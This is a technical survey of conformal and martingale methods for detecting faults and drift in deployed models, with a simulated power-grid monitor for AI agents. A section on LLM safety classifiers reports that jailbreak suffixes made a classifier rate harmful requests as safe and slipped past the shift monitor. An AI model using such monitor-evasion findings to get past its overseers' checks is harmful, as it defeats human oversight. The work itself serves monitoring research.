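Liu and colleagues apply restarting to Shaer and colleagues' fee-based method, which uses a fixed calibration set. In the original method, any constant bet incurs the fee repeatedly while outputs are normal. Liu and colleagues prove that the original method's expected detection delay therefore grows linearly with the length of this normal period, unless the fee exactly matches the calibration set's bias.

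They treat the choice of bet as an investment problem with three assets. One is cash, another gains when scores rise, and the third gains when scores fall. The method works as follows:

1. Before each output, a new portfolio starts with its share of the initial money. The shares follow almost the same formula as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's.
2. The portfolio spreads its money over all possible fixed mixes of the three assets.
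3. As outputs arrive, the mixes that suit them grow and come to dominate the portfolio.
4. The monitor adds up all the portfolios to find the overall balance between the assets, and uses that balance as its next bet.

The engineer sets only the false-alarm limit and the accepted chance of an unrepresentative calibration set. Shaer and colleagues' version also needs a maximum bet, a cutoff below which it places no bet, a smoothing constant and a warm-up period. The best values depend on when the fault will occur, which nobody knows in advance.

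In the simulation from the previous section, with 4,000 normal outputs before the shift, restarting cut the median delay from 216 outputs to 54. When the mean score instead drifted up gradually, by 0.015 standard deviations per output after 4,000 normal outputs, restarting cut the median delay from 179 outputs to 88.

Liu and colleagues also tested the restarted method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur. The score was the uncertainty of an image classifier's prediction. With 1,000 calibration images and 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones, the restarted method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the older fee-based method and 264 for a growing reference set. Within 100 corrupted images, the restarted method had detected 82% of the shifts and the other two had detected none.

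The advantage disappears when the fault comes early. When the fault began after only 125 clean images, the older method detected it slightly faster, with a median delay of 28 images compared with 33. The older method places no bets during its warm-up, so it had little time to lose money before the fault.

Liu and colleagues prove that the restarted method's expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the healthy period, but their formula is much less useful for predicting how long the delay will be. In the simulation with 4,000 normal outputs, it gives an upper limit of about 15,700 outputs for a typical calibration set, while the measured average was 56.

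### Why a lifetime limit always costs some delay

Under a lifetime limit on false alarms, detection delay has to grow somewhat with the length of the healthy period. Suppose a monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a long healthy stream is split into 1,000 windows. The chances of a false alarm in each window add up to at most 1%, so at least one window has a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000. To detect a fault that starts at the beginning of that window before the window ends, the monitor needs evidence that normal outputs would produce with a probability of no more than 1 in 100,000. With a KL divergence of 0.72, collecting that much evidence takes about 16 outputs.

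A longer stream contains more windows, so each gets less of the 1%. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove that every monitor with a lifetime limit has some fault times at which its expected delay is at least of the order of the logarithm of the healthy period. For the shift of 1.2 standard deviations, each doubling of the healthy period adds about one output to the delay. A monitor that guarantees only an average run length avoids this problem because its allowance for false alarms grows with every output.

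Computing time and memory can matter more than this extra delay. A direct version of the restarted portfolio needs computation proportional to t² at output t. Liu and colleagues found a faster algorithm that processed 12,000 outputs in 43 seconds instead of 242, but it used 7.8 gibibytes of memory instead of 0.8. They estimate that a computer with 32 gibibytes could run it for roughly 20,000 outputs, which would take almost seven months to arrive on the feeder but only 11 minutes at 30 outputs per second. The faster algorithm also does its work in bursts, so some decisions may come late even though the average is a few milliseconds per output.

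Engineers could reset the monitor whenever the memory fills up, but each reset brings a new chance of a false alarm. At 30 outputs per second and a 5% limit per run, false alarms could come as often as once every 3.7 hours. On a fast stream, guaranteeing an average run length with a few fixed bets may be more practical, because the monitor only has to store one running total per bet.

### How a weak score lengthens the delay

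The KL divergence that matters is between the score distributions, because the monitor uses only the scores. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that turning an output into a score cannot increase the KL divergence. The score preserves all of it only if the score is enough to calculate how much more likely the output is under the new distribution than under the old. If the score keeps half of the divergence, the leading-order delay doubles.

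Suppose a forecaster's signed error follows the normal distribution above and its mean moves from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations. If the monitor scores the absolute error instead of the signed error, the KL divergence falls from 0.72 to about 0.30. The leading-order delay for a run length of 10,000 rises from 13 outputs to 31, or from about three hours to almost eight on the feeder. The signed error also revealed the change sooner in the wine experiment.

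Smaller faults take much longer to detect. Halving the shift to 0.6 standard deviations divides the KL divergence by four and raises the delay to 51 outputs. A shift of 0.1 takes about 1,840 outputs, which is about a minute at 30 outputs per second but 19 days on the feeder. A score with half as much normal variation would double each shift in standard deviations and divide these delays by four. Changing the alarm threshold to get a similar reduction would cause many more false alarms.

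The ImageNet-C results show the same effect with real images. These are the restarted method's median delays after 8,000 clean images:

| Calibration images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 119 | 84 | 47 | 1,065 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 45 | 31 | 131 |
| 4,000 | 47 | 38 | 29 | 100 |

"Digital" corruptions changed the classifier's uncertainty least, so they took longest to detect. More calibration images helped at first because they lowered the penalty on each bet. With 100 images, the penalty was larger than the signal from some corruptions, and the monitor often missed a change in brightness. But increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 4,000 images shortened the delay for digital corruptions by only about 30 images, and they still took more than three times as long to detect as weather corruptions. At that point, a better score would help more than further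 calibration data.

Starting with 100 calibration images, a growing reference set detected the digital corruptions after a median of 384 images instead of 1,065, because the 8,000 clean images had been added to it. An operator who starts with little calibration data may therefore prefer a growing set, despite the risk of contamination.

### When one bad output does the damage

Accumulating evidence does not help if the first faulty output causes the harm, as the unit error did on the simulated feeder. A delay of 13 outputs would mean three hours of bad setpoints, and even an alarm on the second faulty output would come 15 minutes too late.

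The monitor has to detect such a fault from one output, but with 999 calibration records, one output can multiply the wealth by at most 1,000. A restarted monitor with a threshold of 35,040 therefore needs at least two faulty outputs to raise an alarm if it has no earlier evidence, whatever bets it uses. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would allow an alarm after one output, but the guaranteed average run length on the feeder would fall from a year to about ten days.

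A separate check on each setpoint that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.001 causes about 35 false alarms a year on the feeder. With normally distributed scores and a large calibration set, it catches 99.8% of setpoints whose scores are 6 standard deviations too high, but only 3% of those whose scores are 1.2 standard deviations too high. If a fault of the smaller size persists, the check takes an average of 34 setpoints, or more than eight hours, to detect it. The check therefore suits large errors, and a restarted monitor suits small, lasting ones. Neither would catch a small error that does its damage at once, unless engineers find a score that clearly separates it from normal setpoints.

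## Telling harmful change from ordinary drift

A monitor that can detect a small, lasting fault will also detect harmless seasonal changes. A martingale can raise an alarm about the heat pumps in the earlier example, even though they did no harm. This alarm is statistically correct because the outputs did change, but an operator who gets many like it will stop responding. Engineers can adjust the data for changes they expect or let the alarm threshold adapt to recent outputs, but either approach can also hide a fault.

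### How normal streams break exchangeability

The scores shift slowly with the seasons and later return, but new equipment can change them overnight. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) set out to monitor Melbourne's 79 pedestrian counters but kept only 61, dropping those that had moved or had too many gaps in their data.

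A model update changes every score at once, even when the new model is better. If a new forecaster halves the typical error, a fault that doubles its errors only returns them to the old level, so they look normal compared with the old calibration set. Engineers who have saved past inputs can run the new model on them to build a new calibration set before deployment.

The hardest problem is autocorrelation, where each output resembles the one before. Outputs can be autocorrelated because their inputs are. In the synthetic streams of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), autocorrelation and seasonality in upstream variables carried through to the values computed from them. A forecaster that depends on the weather will probably have runs of bad hours because bad weather tends to last for hours.

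Suppose the scores on the simulated feeder follow a normal distribution, successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the top 1% of scores set off the alarm. With a long enough record, the false-alarm rate is still 1%, or about 350 a year. But after one false alarm, the chance that the next output also triggers one is about 54% instead of 1%. The false alarms therefore arrive in bursts separated by long quiet periods. An operator who sees four alarms in an hour would reasonably conclude that something is wrong.

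These bursts are a bigger problem when the monitor accumulates evidence. The chance that three independent outputs in a row all have p-values of 0.01 or less is one in a million. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about one in 300. Seven such p-values in a row are enough to cross the one-year CUSUM threshold from the earlier example, which would happen several times a year with this correlation.

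Raising the threshold until the false alarms stop reduces a detector's power to find real changes. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compared detectors on network traffic, all set to the same false-alarm rate. The detector that ignored autocorrelation lost power, mostly on small changes. The detector that modelled autocorrelation directly found the most changes, with similar or shorter delays on those that all the detectors found.

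A conformal monitor can do something similar by scoring only the part of each error that the previous error does not predict. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the errors shifts the new score by only 0.23 standard deviations. Detection takes about 19 times as many outputs as it would if the original scores were independent. A monitor that detects the shift much faster probably raises more false alarms than its operators think.

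### Reweighting the record

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of a model's inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. A cold winter is an example if the forecaster is still as accurate on each kind of evening.

Weighted conformal p-values handle this by giving more weight to calibration records that resemble the new inputs. The weight w of a record is the *density ratio*, which is how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were in the record. The p-value becomes

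p = (w of the new output + total w of calibration records that score at least as high) / (w of the new output + total w of all calibration records)

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose the calibration set contains 900 mild evenings and 99 cold ones, and the forecaster makes larger errors in the cold. About 10% of evenings used to be cold, but this winter half are. Cold evenings therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and mild ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. On a new cold evening, the forecaster makes an error that only nine calibration records exceed, all from cold evenings. The ordinary p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01, so a 1% monitor raises an alarm. The weighted p-value is (5 + 9 × 5)/1,000 = 0.05 because errors this large are five times as common this winter, so the monitor stays silent.

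Unequal weights reduce the amount of usable data. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 999 records have an effective sample size of about 360. If none of the records come from cold evenings, weighting cannot help.

### How WATCH decides when to adapt

WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, runs two martingales in parallel, one on the inputs alone and the other on the model's errors.

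1. The input monitor scores each new input by its distance from its nearest neighbours among earlier inputs, and bets that the inputs have changed.
2. The main monitor scores each prediction by its absolute error. At first it gives every calibration record the same weight.
3. When the input monitor's wealth crosses a set level, the main monitor stops adding to its calibration set and starts reweighting it. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its probabilities supply the density ratios. WATCH updates these with every output.
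4. If the reweighted p-values look uniform, the main monitor's wealth stays low and nobody gets an alarm.
5. If the p-values still come out too low or too high, the wealth grows until the main monitor raises an alarm.

Comparing the two monitors also suggests a cause. If both have reacted, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor has reacted, the likely cause is a *concept shift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. But a change in something that no input records, such as a new electricity tariff, would also look like a concept shift.

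When an input is far from anything on record, its own weight dominates the formula and keeps its p-value high. WATCH then leaves that weight out of the numerator, which lowers the p-value and raises the alarm sooner.

In one test, a neural network predicted people's use of medical care from a US survey. The later records came disproportionately from younger, better-educated people, but this shift did no harm, because the network's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. On slightly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as an ordinary martingale.

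WATCH's success depends on the classifier that supplies its weights. In a synthetic example, WATCH raised an alarm over a shift when the weights came from logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new. When a neural network supplied the weights, WATCH adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm. An alarm can therefore mean that the reweighting is poor, even though the monitored model is fine.

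Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the monitors detected concept shifts, which they simulated by altering the true values. They compared WATCH with the loss-tracking method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model*, which counts how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval. These are the average delays in outputs:

| Data | False-alarm limit | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Loss tracking |
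|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 1% over lifetime | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 1% over lifetime | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductivity | 1% over lifetime | 173 | 170 | 803 |
| Medical survey | Run length 20,000 | 102 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | Run length 20,000 | 156 | 157 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | Run length 20,000 | 143 | 142 | 193 |

Detection is fast because of the martingale, since reweighting made almost no difference to the delay. WATCH's large lead over loss tracking in detection speed also mostly disappears when both methods guarantee only an average run length. WATCH still takes less time to compute. In a similar test, a run on the bike-sharing data took less than a second with WATCH and more than two minutes with loss tracking.

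### What WATCH needs to work

The input monitor and the weights need only inputs, but the main monitor needs the true value for every prediction. For a day-ahead forecast on the feeder, this adds a day to the detection delay, during which the forecaster sends another 95 outputs. WATCH in this form cannot monitor the dispatcher, because setpoints have no true values.

WATCH's false-alarm guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than the paper's first versions stated. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that correctly weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution. They later used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review their theory, found a gap, and corrected the theorem.

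Their counterexample has three outputs, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third repeats the second if the first two differ, and otherwise it is another fair coin flip. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. A gambler who bets on this gains 8.3% on average even though nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

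The corrected theorem assumes that the next output can depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The experiments meet this assumption because their records are independent. Grid load does not, because the next hour's demand usually depends on whether demand has been rising or falling. The corrected theorem therefore does not cover the autocorrelated streams that many critical systems produce.

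A second gap, which the paper acknowledges, appears once WATCH starts reweighting. All its p-values then share one fixed calibration set, which makes them dependent, as described earlier. The theorem therefore covers only the first reweighted p-value, unless engineers collect new calibration data for every output or have so much of it that sampling error is negligible.

### Safety classifiers and weights that silently stop working

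*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests detection and reweighting on four models that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. These models rarely get true labels in real time, so the monitor uses only their scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm thresholds from 50 simulated normal streams, so the thresholds have no conformal guarantee.

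Each of 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream with no change. It eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the remaining tests failed only because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts depending on the classifier and the type of change, so a threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another.

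These results provide little evidence about whether a monitor would detect a classifier getting worse. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. In one category, the software truncated long texts, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of them before they reached the classifier. The jailbreaks were real, but Leong inserted them at a chosen moment, so the study did not test drift as it develops in a live service.

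A separate test used 22 prompts with suffixes that had caused one classifier to score harmful requests as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

The reweighting step failed less visibly, because the software reported no error. After an alarm, a logistic regression estimates the density ratios from each classifier's internal representation of the prompts, which has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. With only a few hundred prompts, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly for three of the four classifiers. For those three, it treated every calibration record as unlike the new prompts and gave them all the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the reweighting had no effect.

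The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because equal weights give the highest possible value, 300 out of 300. A better check is to split normal data at random and test whether the regression can tell the halves apart. For one classifier, the regression did this with 94% accuracy on its training data but did little better than chance on new data, so it had overfit.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions partly solved the problem. For the jailbreaks, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not test the fix on the other shifts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift, and density ratios are not guaranteed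 to correct it.

### Letting the threshold follow the stream

Other methods adapt to the scores themselves, without asking why they have changed. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues used in Melbourne, adjusts the alarm level α after every output:

new α = old α + γ × (target − 1) after an alarm, or old α + γ × target after no alarm

Here γ is a small step size. With a 1% target, one alarm lowers α by as much as 99 outputs without an alarm raise it. The level α can settle only if there are about 99 such outputs for each alarm, so the long-run alarm rate approaches 1% however the data change.

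The Melbourne monitor compares hourly counts with a neural network's predictions. The researchers calibrated it on the second half of 2022 and tested it on the next two years. At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, a fixed conformal threshold raised them in 2.4% of hours, and the adaptive one in 1.1%.

They also replayed data from the pandemic, when counts fell by an order of magnitude even though the counters were working properly. In the first month, the fixed threshold flagged 68% of hours and the adaptive one flagged 42%. The fixed threshold took 88 days to recover, compared with 19 for the adaptive one. The researchers do not call this a success, because in the first few days such a drop looks the same as a coordinated attack on the counters.

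Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, adapt the weights of past scores instead. Time-series foundation models are forecasters pre-trained on large collections of data, which engineers can apply to a new signal without further training. The method works as follows:

1. The model forecasts each value from 1 to 15 steps ahead, and the absolute error of each forecast is a score.
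2. For each of the 15 horizons, the monitor computes a weighted p-value from past scores.
3. The median of the 15 p-values decides whether to raise an alarm.
4. After every ten outputs, the monitor adjusts the weights to bring the recent p-values closer to a uniform distribution.

If errors follow a daily cycle, the method learns to give more weight to past records from the same part of the cycle. The bound on the false-alarm rate does not require exchangeability. It equals α plus a penalty, which is the weighted average of how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if the new score were swapped with each past one. If the penalty is 0.05, a 1% monitor can have a false-alarm rate of up to 6%. Operators cannot normally calculate the penalty. The theorem behind the bound also assumes that the weights are chosen in advance, whereas this method learns them from the scores.

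With the Chronos forecaster, the method had an average calibration error of 0.025 on seven collections of real signals, compared with 0.038 for a fixed conformal record. Its highest detection score was 0.91, against 0.86, but this result is less informative because the measure gives full credit for an anomaly if the monitor flags any point in it. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues found that this measure rated good and bad detectors almost equally.

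### When a slow fault looks like a season

Adaptive conformal inference treats every alarm as an error, including the real ones. If the dispatcher on the feeder developed a permanent fault, the rule would keep lowering α until about one output in a hundred set off the alarm, which is roughly one alarm a day, the same as from a healthy dispatcher. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that after a transition their method "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", and count this as an advantage because it prevents repeated alarms. This helps if somebody acts on the first alarm, but a slow fault may never set one off.

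Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution and their mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. One monitor compares each error with a frozen record from before the rise, and another with the last 30 days. Both raise an alarm for the top 1%. They would have these alarm rates:

| Time since the rise began | Frozen record | Last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1% | about 1.5% |
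| 3 months | 7.7% | about 1.5% |
| 1 year | 91% | about 1.5% |

If the forecaster is deteriorating, the monitor with the rolling record accepts a fault that grows to more than three and a half standard deviations. If the rise is harmless, for example because new solar panels have made demand less predictable and the operator has enough reserves, the frozen monitor eventually raises 87 useless alarms a day. The scores are identical in both cases, so no threshold or betting strategy can tell them apart without information from another source.

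A monitor that responds mainly to sudden changes avoids useless alarms from ordinary drift but is more likely to miss slow faults. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) presents a detector for attacks on industrial systems whose scores emphasise sudden rises, and acknowledges that these scores are less sensitive to slow shifts.

WATCH gets some of the missing information from the inputs. Its weights depend on how the inputs have changed, so if a forecaster gets worse on the same kinds of evening as before, the weights do not mask the decline. This makes WATCH safer than methods that adapt to the errors themselves, but only where true values arrive in time.

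A second safeguard is to keep a frozen reference alongside a rolling one. Leong froze the reference in the tests but recommends a rolling one for long deployments, where harmless drift would otherwise cause false alarms. An operator can use the rolling reference for immediate alarms, while an engineer checks the frozen reference's alarm rate once a month. In the example, that rate has doubled after one month and is almost eight times its target after three, which leaves time to investigate before the errors become large.

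The engineer can then decide whether to recalibrate, which is sometimes necessary. Leong found that the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when one classifier received a realistic mix of harmless prompts, including stories, code and long conversations. Recalibrating on that mix lowered the rate to 2.6%, but this was safe only because the prompts were known to be harmless. Recalibrating on unchecked data could contaminate the calibration set.

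A review has to establish what changed, when it changed, and whether the outputs since then have been acceptable. Maintenance logs and model update records can answer some of these questions. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) presents a method that gives a range of likely times for the change. One version allows for dependence between outputs that weakens as they get further apart in time. In the paper's simulations with dependent data, the ranges stayed close to the true change. The engineer can then check the records from after the estimated change before adding them to a new calibration set.

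Limits that never adapt provide further protection. For example, the permitted voltage band on the feeder is the same in every season, however often engineers recalibrate. In Melbourne, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues checked pedestrian counts against the fact that people who walk into a junction must also leave it, unless they enter a building or station. Adding this check cut the median delay in detecting coordinated false counts from 95 hours to 31.

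It helped much less with false counts that grew slowly over 30 days. The median delay fell only from 88 hours to 79, and the monitor still missed 26% of these attacks within a week. After a week, the false counts had reached less than a quarter of their full size, so the test does not show whether the adaptive threshold would have caught them later or come to treat them as normal.

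## Checking AI agents in a simulated power grid

The simulated feeder used as an example so far comes from a test of GridAnchor, a monitor that covers every step from score to response. Bahi and Masrur tested it on recorded messages to see which errors it caught. They also tested it in a closed loop, where its corrections affected what the batteries and generators did next.

### The feeder, the agents and the planted errors

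The feeder has 97 buses at 20 kilovolts. Its loads peak at 10.6 megawatts, but it has 45.7 megawatts of wind, solar and other renewable generation, so voltages rise on windy days. Without control, the voltage at one or more buses would be outside the permitted band in 31% of the year's 15-minute steps. To prevent this, the dispatcher can charge batteries in six zones or curtail (cut back) generation.

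All three agents are small neural networks. The forecaster has about 23,000 parameters and the state estimator 221,000. The dispatcher is a language model with 830,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, mostly digits and labels. Bahi and Masrur trained it from scratch to imitate an expert controller that knows the true state of the feeder.

GridAnchor checks each forecast, voltage estimate and setpoint as a separate *claim*. The dispatcher's two statements about its action, one of which gives the total curtailment, also count as claims. There are up to about 300 claims per step.

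Real errors are rare in operating logs, so the researchers built CPH-Bench, a generator that plants eight types of error in the agents' messages. The errors include wrong units, stale messages, slow drifts and statements that don't match the dispatcher's own setpoints. Each planted episode lasts one to four steps. The later agents receive the corrupted message, so an error can spread down the chain. The researchers trained GridAnchor's scoring network on episodes from 208 days of the simulated year and used other days for the tests.

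### One step through the monitor

Suppose the forecaster puts a village's load at 2 megawatts instead of 0.2. If GridAnchor catches the error, the step goes like this:

1. GridAnchor computes the physics residuals. The forecasts now imply about 1.8 megawatts more demand than the substation meter shows.
2. A neural network reads the residuals for every bus, every zone and the whole feeder, and gives each claim an anomaly score. It also estimates what the forecasts and voltages should have been and which agent caused the error.
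3. Each score becomes a p-value through its rank among calibration scores of the same class.
4. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a 10% target, selects the claims to flag. If it flags only the village's load, that claim's p-value must be at most 0.1/300, or about 0.00033.
5. GridAnchor names the agent most likely to have caused the error, choosing among those with a flagged claim.
6. It replaces the flagged forecast with the last value for that load that passed the check, then reruns the estimator. If it still flags any voltages, it replaces them with the network's own estimates. It then asks the dispatcher for new setpoints.
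7. If the new message passes, its setpoints go to the equipment. If not, GridAnchor calculates the smallest change to the setpoints that keeps the predicted voltages within a narrowed band.

If step 4 flags nothing, the original setpoints take effect unchanged.

Flagging a single claim requires about 3,000 calibration scores in its class, because of the limit on the smallest p-value. The 39 calibration days contain 3,744 steps. Even the smallest class, the dispatcher's statements, has about 7,500 scores from these steps, although the scores are not independent.

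The narrowed band in step 7 also comes from a conformal calculation. Bahi and Masrur ran the whole system on calibration days with planted errors. At each of 319 repaired steps, they recorded the largest gap at any bus between the predicted and resulting voltages. They used the 304th smallest gap as a safety margin. If a new gap is exchangeable with the recorded ones, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than this margin, by the same rank argument as for p-values. The margin is 0.67% of nominal voltage, so the system repairs setpoints to keep predicted voltages at most 4.33% above nominal. The step with the unit error ended at 4.3% above nominal, which matches this limit.

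Reaching a decision takes 4.0 milliseconds, and the full check with repair takes a median of 9.3 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the 15 minutes between setpoints.

### Why one error makes correct claims look wrong

On steps without planted errors, GridAnchor's false-alarm rates were close to their targets. It flagged 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% of correct claims at target rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. But when a correct claim shared a step with a wrong one, the false-alarm rate at the 5% target rose to 16.74%.

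This happens because claims share residuals. In the village example, the 1.8 megawatts of excess demand could come from any load on the feeder, so the error makes other forecasts look more suspicious too. Grid engineers call an extreme form of this *swamping*. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) gives an example with three buses and six power meters. Two of the meters read too high by the same amount, so they agree with each other. The largest residual then belongs to a third meter, which the standard test would flag even though its reading is correct.

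With a 10% target, the false discovery rate also rose, from 10.7% on steps without planted errors to 46.8% during episodes. The proof by Bates and colleagues that Benjamini-Hochberg works with conformal p-values assumes that the outputs are independent. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker assumption, that the scores of correct claims stay exchangeable with the calibration scores whatever the wrong claims are. Swamping breaks even this condition, because a wrong claim raises the scores of the correct claims around it.

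Benjamini-Hochberg can then make the problem worse. Its cutoff rises with the number of claims it flags, from 0.00033 for one claim to 0.0033 for ten. When a message has many wrong claims, the cutoff therefore rises just as the p-values of nearby correct claims fall.

The overall false discovery rate of 0.181 understates how many of the flags an operator sees would be false alarms, because it counts steps without flags as zero and only about a fifth of steps had a flag. On steps with at least one flag, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were actually correct, so GridAnchor's flags are a poor guide to which number is wrong.

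When GridAnchor flagged something during an episode, the scoring network identified the faulty agent 94.7% of the time. Over all steps with a planted error, including those without a flag, it was right 82.2% of the time. Blaming the first flagged agent in the chain was right only 64.5% of the time, because a dispatcher's error can also raise the residuals of the forecasts and voltage estimates it used.

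### Physics checks and consistency checks

Grid operators already use physics to check their measurements. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, part of the manual for a grid-management product, describes a two-step test. The software first adds up the squared residuals, weighted by the accuracy of each meter, and compares the total with a chi-square threshold. If the total exceeds the threshold, it looks for individual measurements with unusually large residuals.

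Bahi and Masrur adapted this test to the agents' claims and compared it with GridAnchor and other detectors. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged as the threshold loosens from catching very few errors to catching all of them. Only 3.7% of the scored messages were wrong, so a random ranking would score about 0.04.

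GridAnchor had an AUPRC of 0.846, compared with 0.837 for an autoencoder and 0.576 for the bad-data test. The 95% confidence interval for GridAnchor's lead over the autoencoder runs from −0.014 to 0.032, so this comparison does not show that GridAnchor is better overall. GridAnchor was clearly better on the dispatcher's messages, with 0.905 against 0.672, because an autoencoder cannot calculate how a setpoint will affect the voltages.

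The consistency check, which recomputes each agent's answer five times, had an AUPRC of 0.830. But it had no information about tolerances, whereas GridAnchor had learned from labels that ignore errors within the permitted tolerance. When the researchers made the consistency check ignore these deviations too, its AUPRC rose to 0.874. Much of GridAnchor's lead over the original consistency check therefore came from the tolerance information in its labels.

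Recomputation works especially well for forecasts. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, recommends that agents report a number only if it comes from a trusted tool and passes a check. Because no physics solver can verify forecasts, it recommends checking their format and range instead. Still, the consistency check achieved an AUPRC of 0.986 on the forecaster's messages, compared with 0.856 for GridAnchor.

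This may not carry over to larger language models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the mistakes language models made with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A reasoning dispatcher could therefore produce the same wrong setpoint five times and pass a consistency check.

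### Stale messages and slow drifts

GridAnchor's results look worse when planted errors of each type are compared only with messages from steps without any episode. On each of the eight types, it scored below the best of the three strongest baselines. Its AUPRC was 0.224 on stale messages and 0.438 on drifts, while the consistency check scored above 0.93 on every type.

When an episode alters a message by less than the tolerance, the main measure counts an alarm on it as false, while the comparison by type leaves the message out. Which is fairer depends on what the operator wants to know. An operator who wants to hear about any malfunction would prefer the consistency check, even if it reports harmless changes.

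A stale message leaves normal-looking residuals because conditions usually change little between steps, but recomputing the answer from current inputs exposes the delay.

Slow drifts leave small residuals too. At a 1% false-alarm rate, GridAnchor flagged only 27% of messages with a drift eight times the size of the forecaster's or estimator's normal error, while the best baseline flagged all of them. This is partly deliberate, since only 26.9% of these messages contained a claim beyond the tolerance. But GridAnchor's drift detection was also unreliable, with an AUPRC that ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 across three training runs that differed only in random seed. When the researchers left drifts out of the training data in one run, AUPRC fell from 0.902 to 0.237. Operators therefore can't count on GridAnchor to catch slow faults of a kind absent from its training data.

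### Preventing voltage violations

In the closed-loop test, the agents ran the feeder for 16 simulated days, four from each season. The researchers repeated this three times with different random seeds and about 126 planted episodes per run. The other detectors used the same re-query and repair steps as GridAnchor, except that they replaced every flagged input with its last accepted value.

They also tested a safety filter based on Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The filter checks whether each proposed action is safe and changes it if not, but it does not look for errors. They used a digital twin as another physics check. It simulates the voltages that the forecasts and setpoints would produce and flags contradictions.

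A *bus-step* is one bus during one 15-minute step. These are averages over the three runs:

| Method | AUPRC | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | Energy curtailed (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 0.0700% | 30.1 |
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0% | 32.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.0119% | 38.8 |
| Consistency check | 0.830 | 0.0009% | 40.1 |
| Bad-data test | 0.576 | 0.0002% | 32.2 |
| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.0002% | 32.2 |
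| Safety filter | – | 0% | 50.0 |
| Expert with true state | – | 0% | 30.0 |

Without a monitor, about 100 of the roughly 149,000 bus-steps in each run were outside the band. GridAnchor prevented all of these violations, and the bad-data test and the digital twin prevented nearly all of them. Their violation rate of 0.0002% corresponds to about one bus leaving the band for one step across all three runs. None of the differences between GridAnchor and the other detectors was statistically significant over 16 days.

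AUPRC was a poor guide to safety in this test. The digital twin had the lowest AUPRC and almost no violations, while the autoencoder had the second-highest AUPRC and the most violations of any monitor. AUPRC weights every wrong message equally, but most wrong forecasts and voltage estimates never lead to an unsafe action. The digital twin misses many of those errors but directly checks whether a setpoint would push a voltage out of its band. Some of the autoencoder's violations may come from the repair margin, which the researchers calibrated for GridAnchor.

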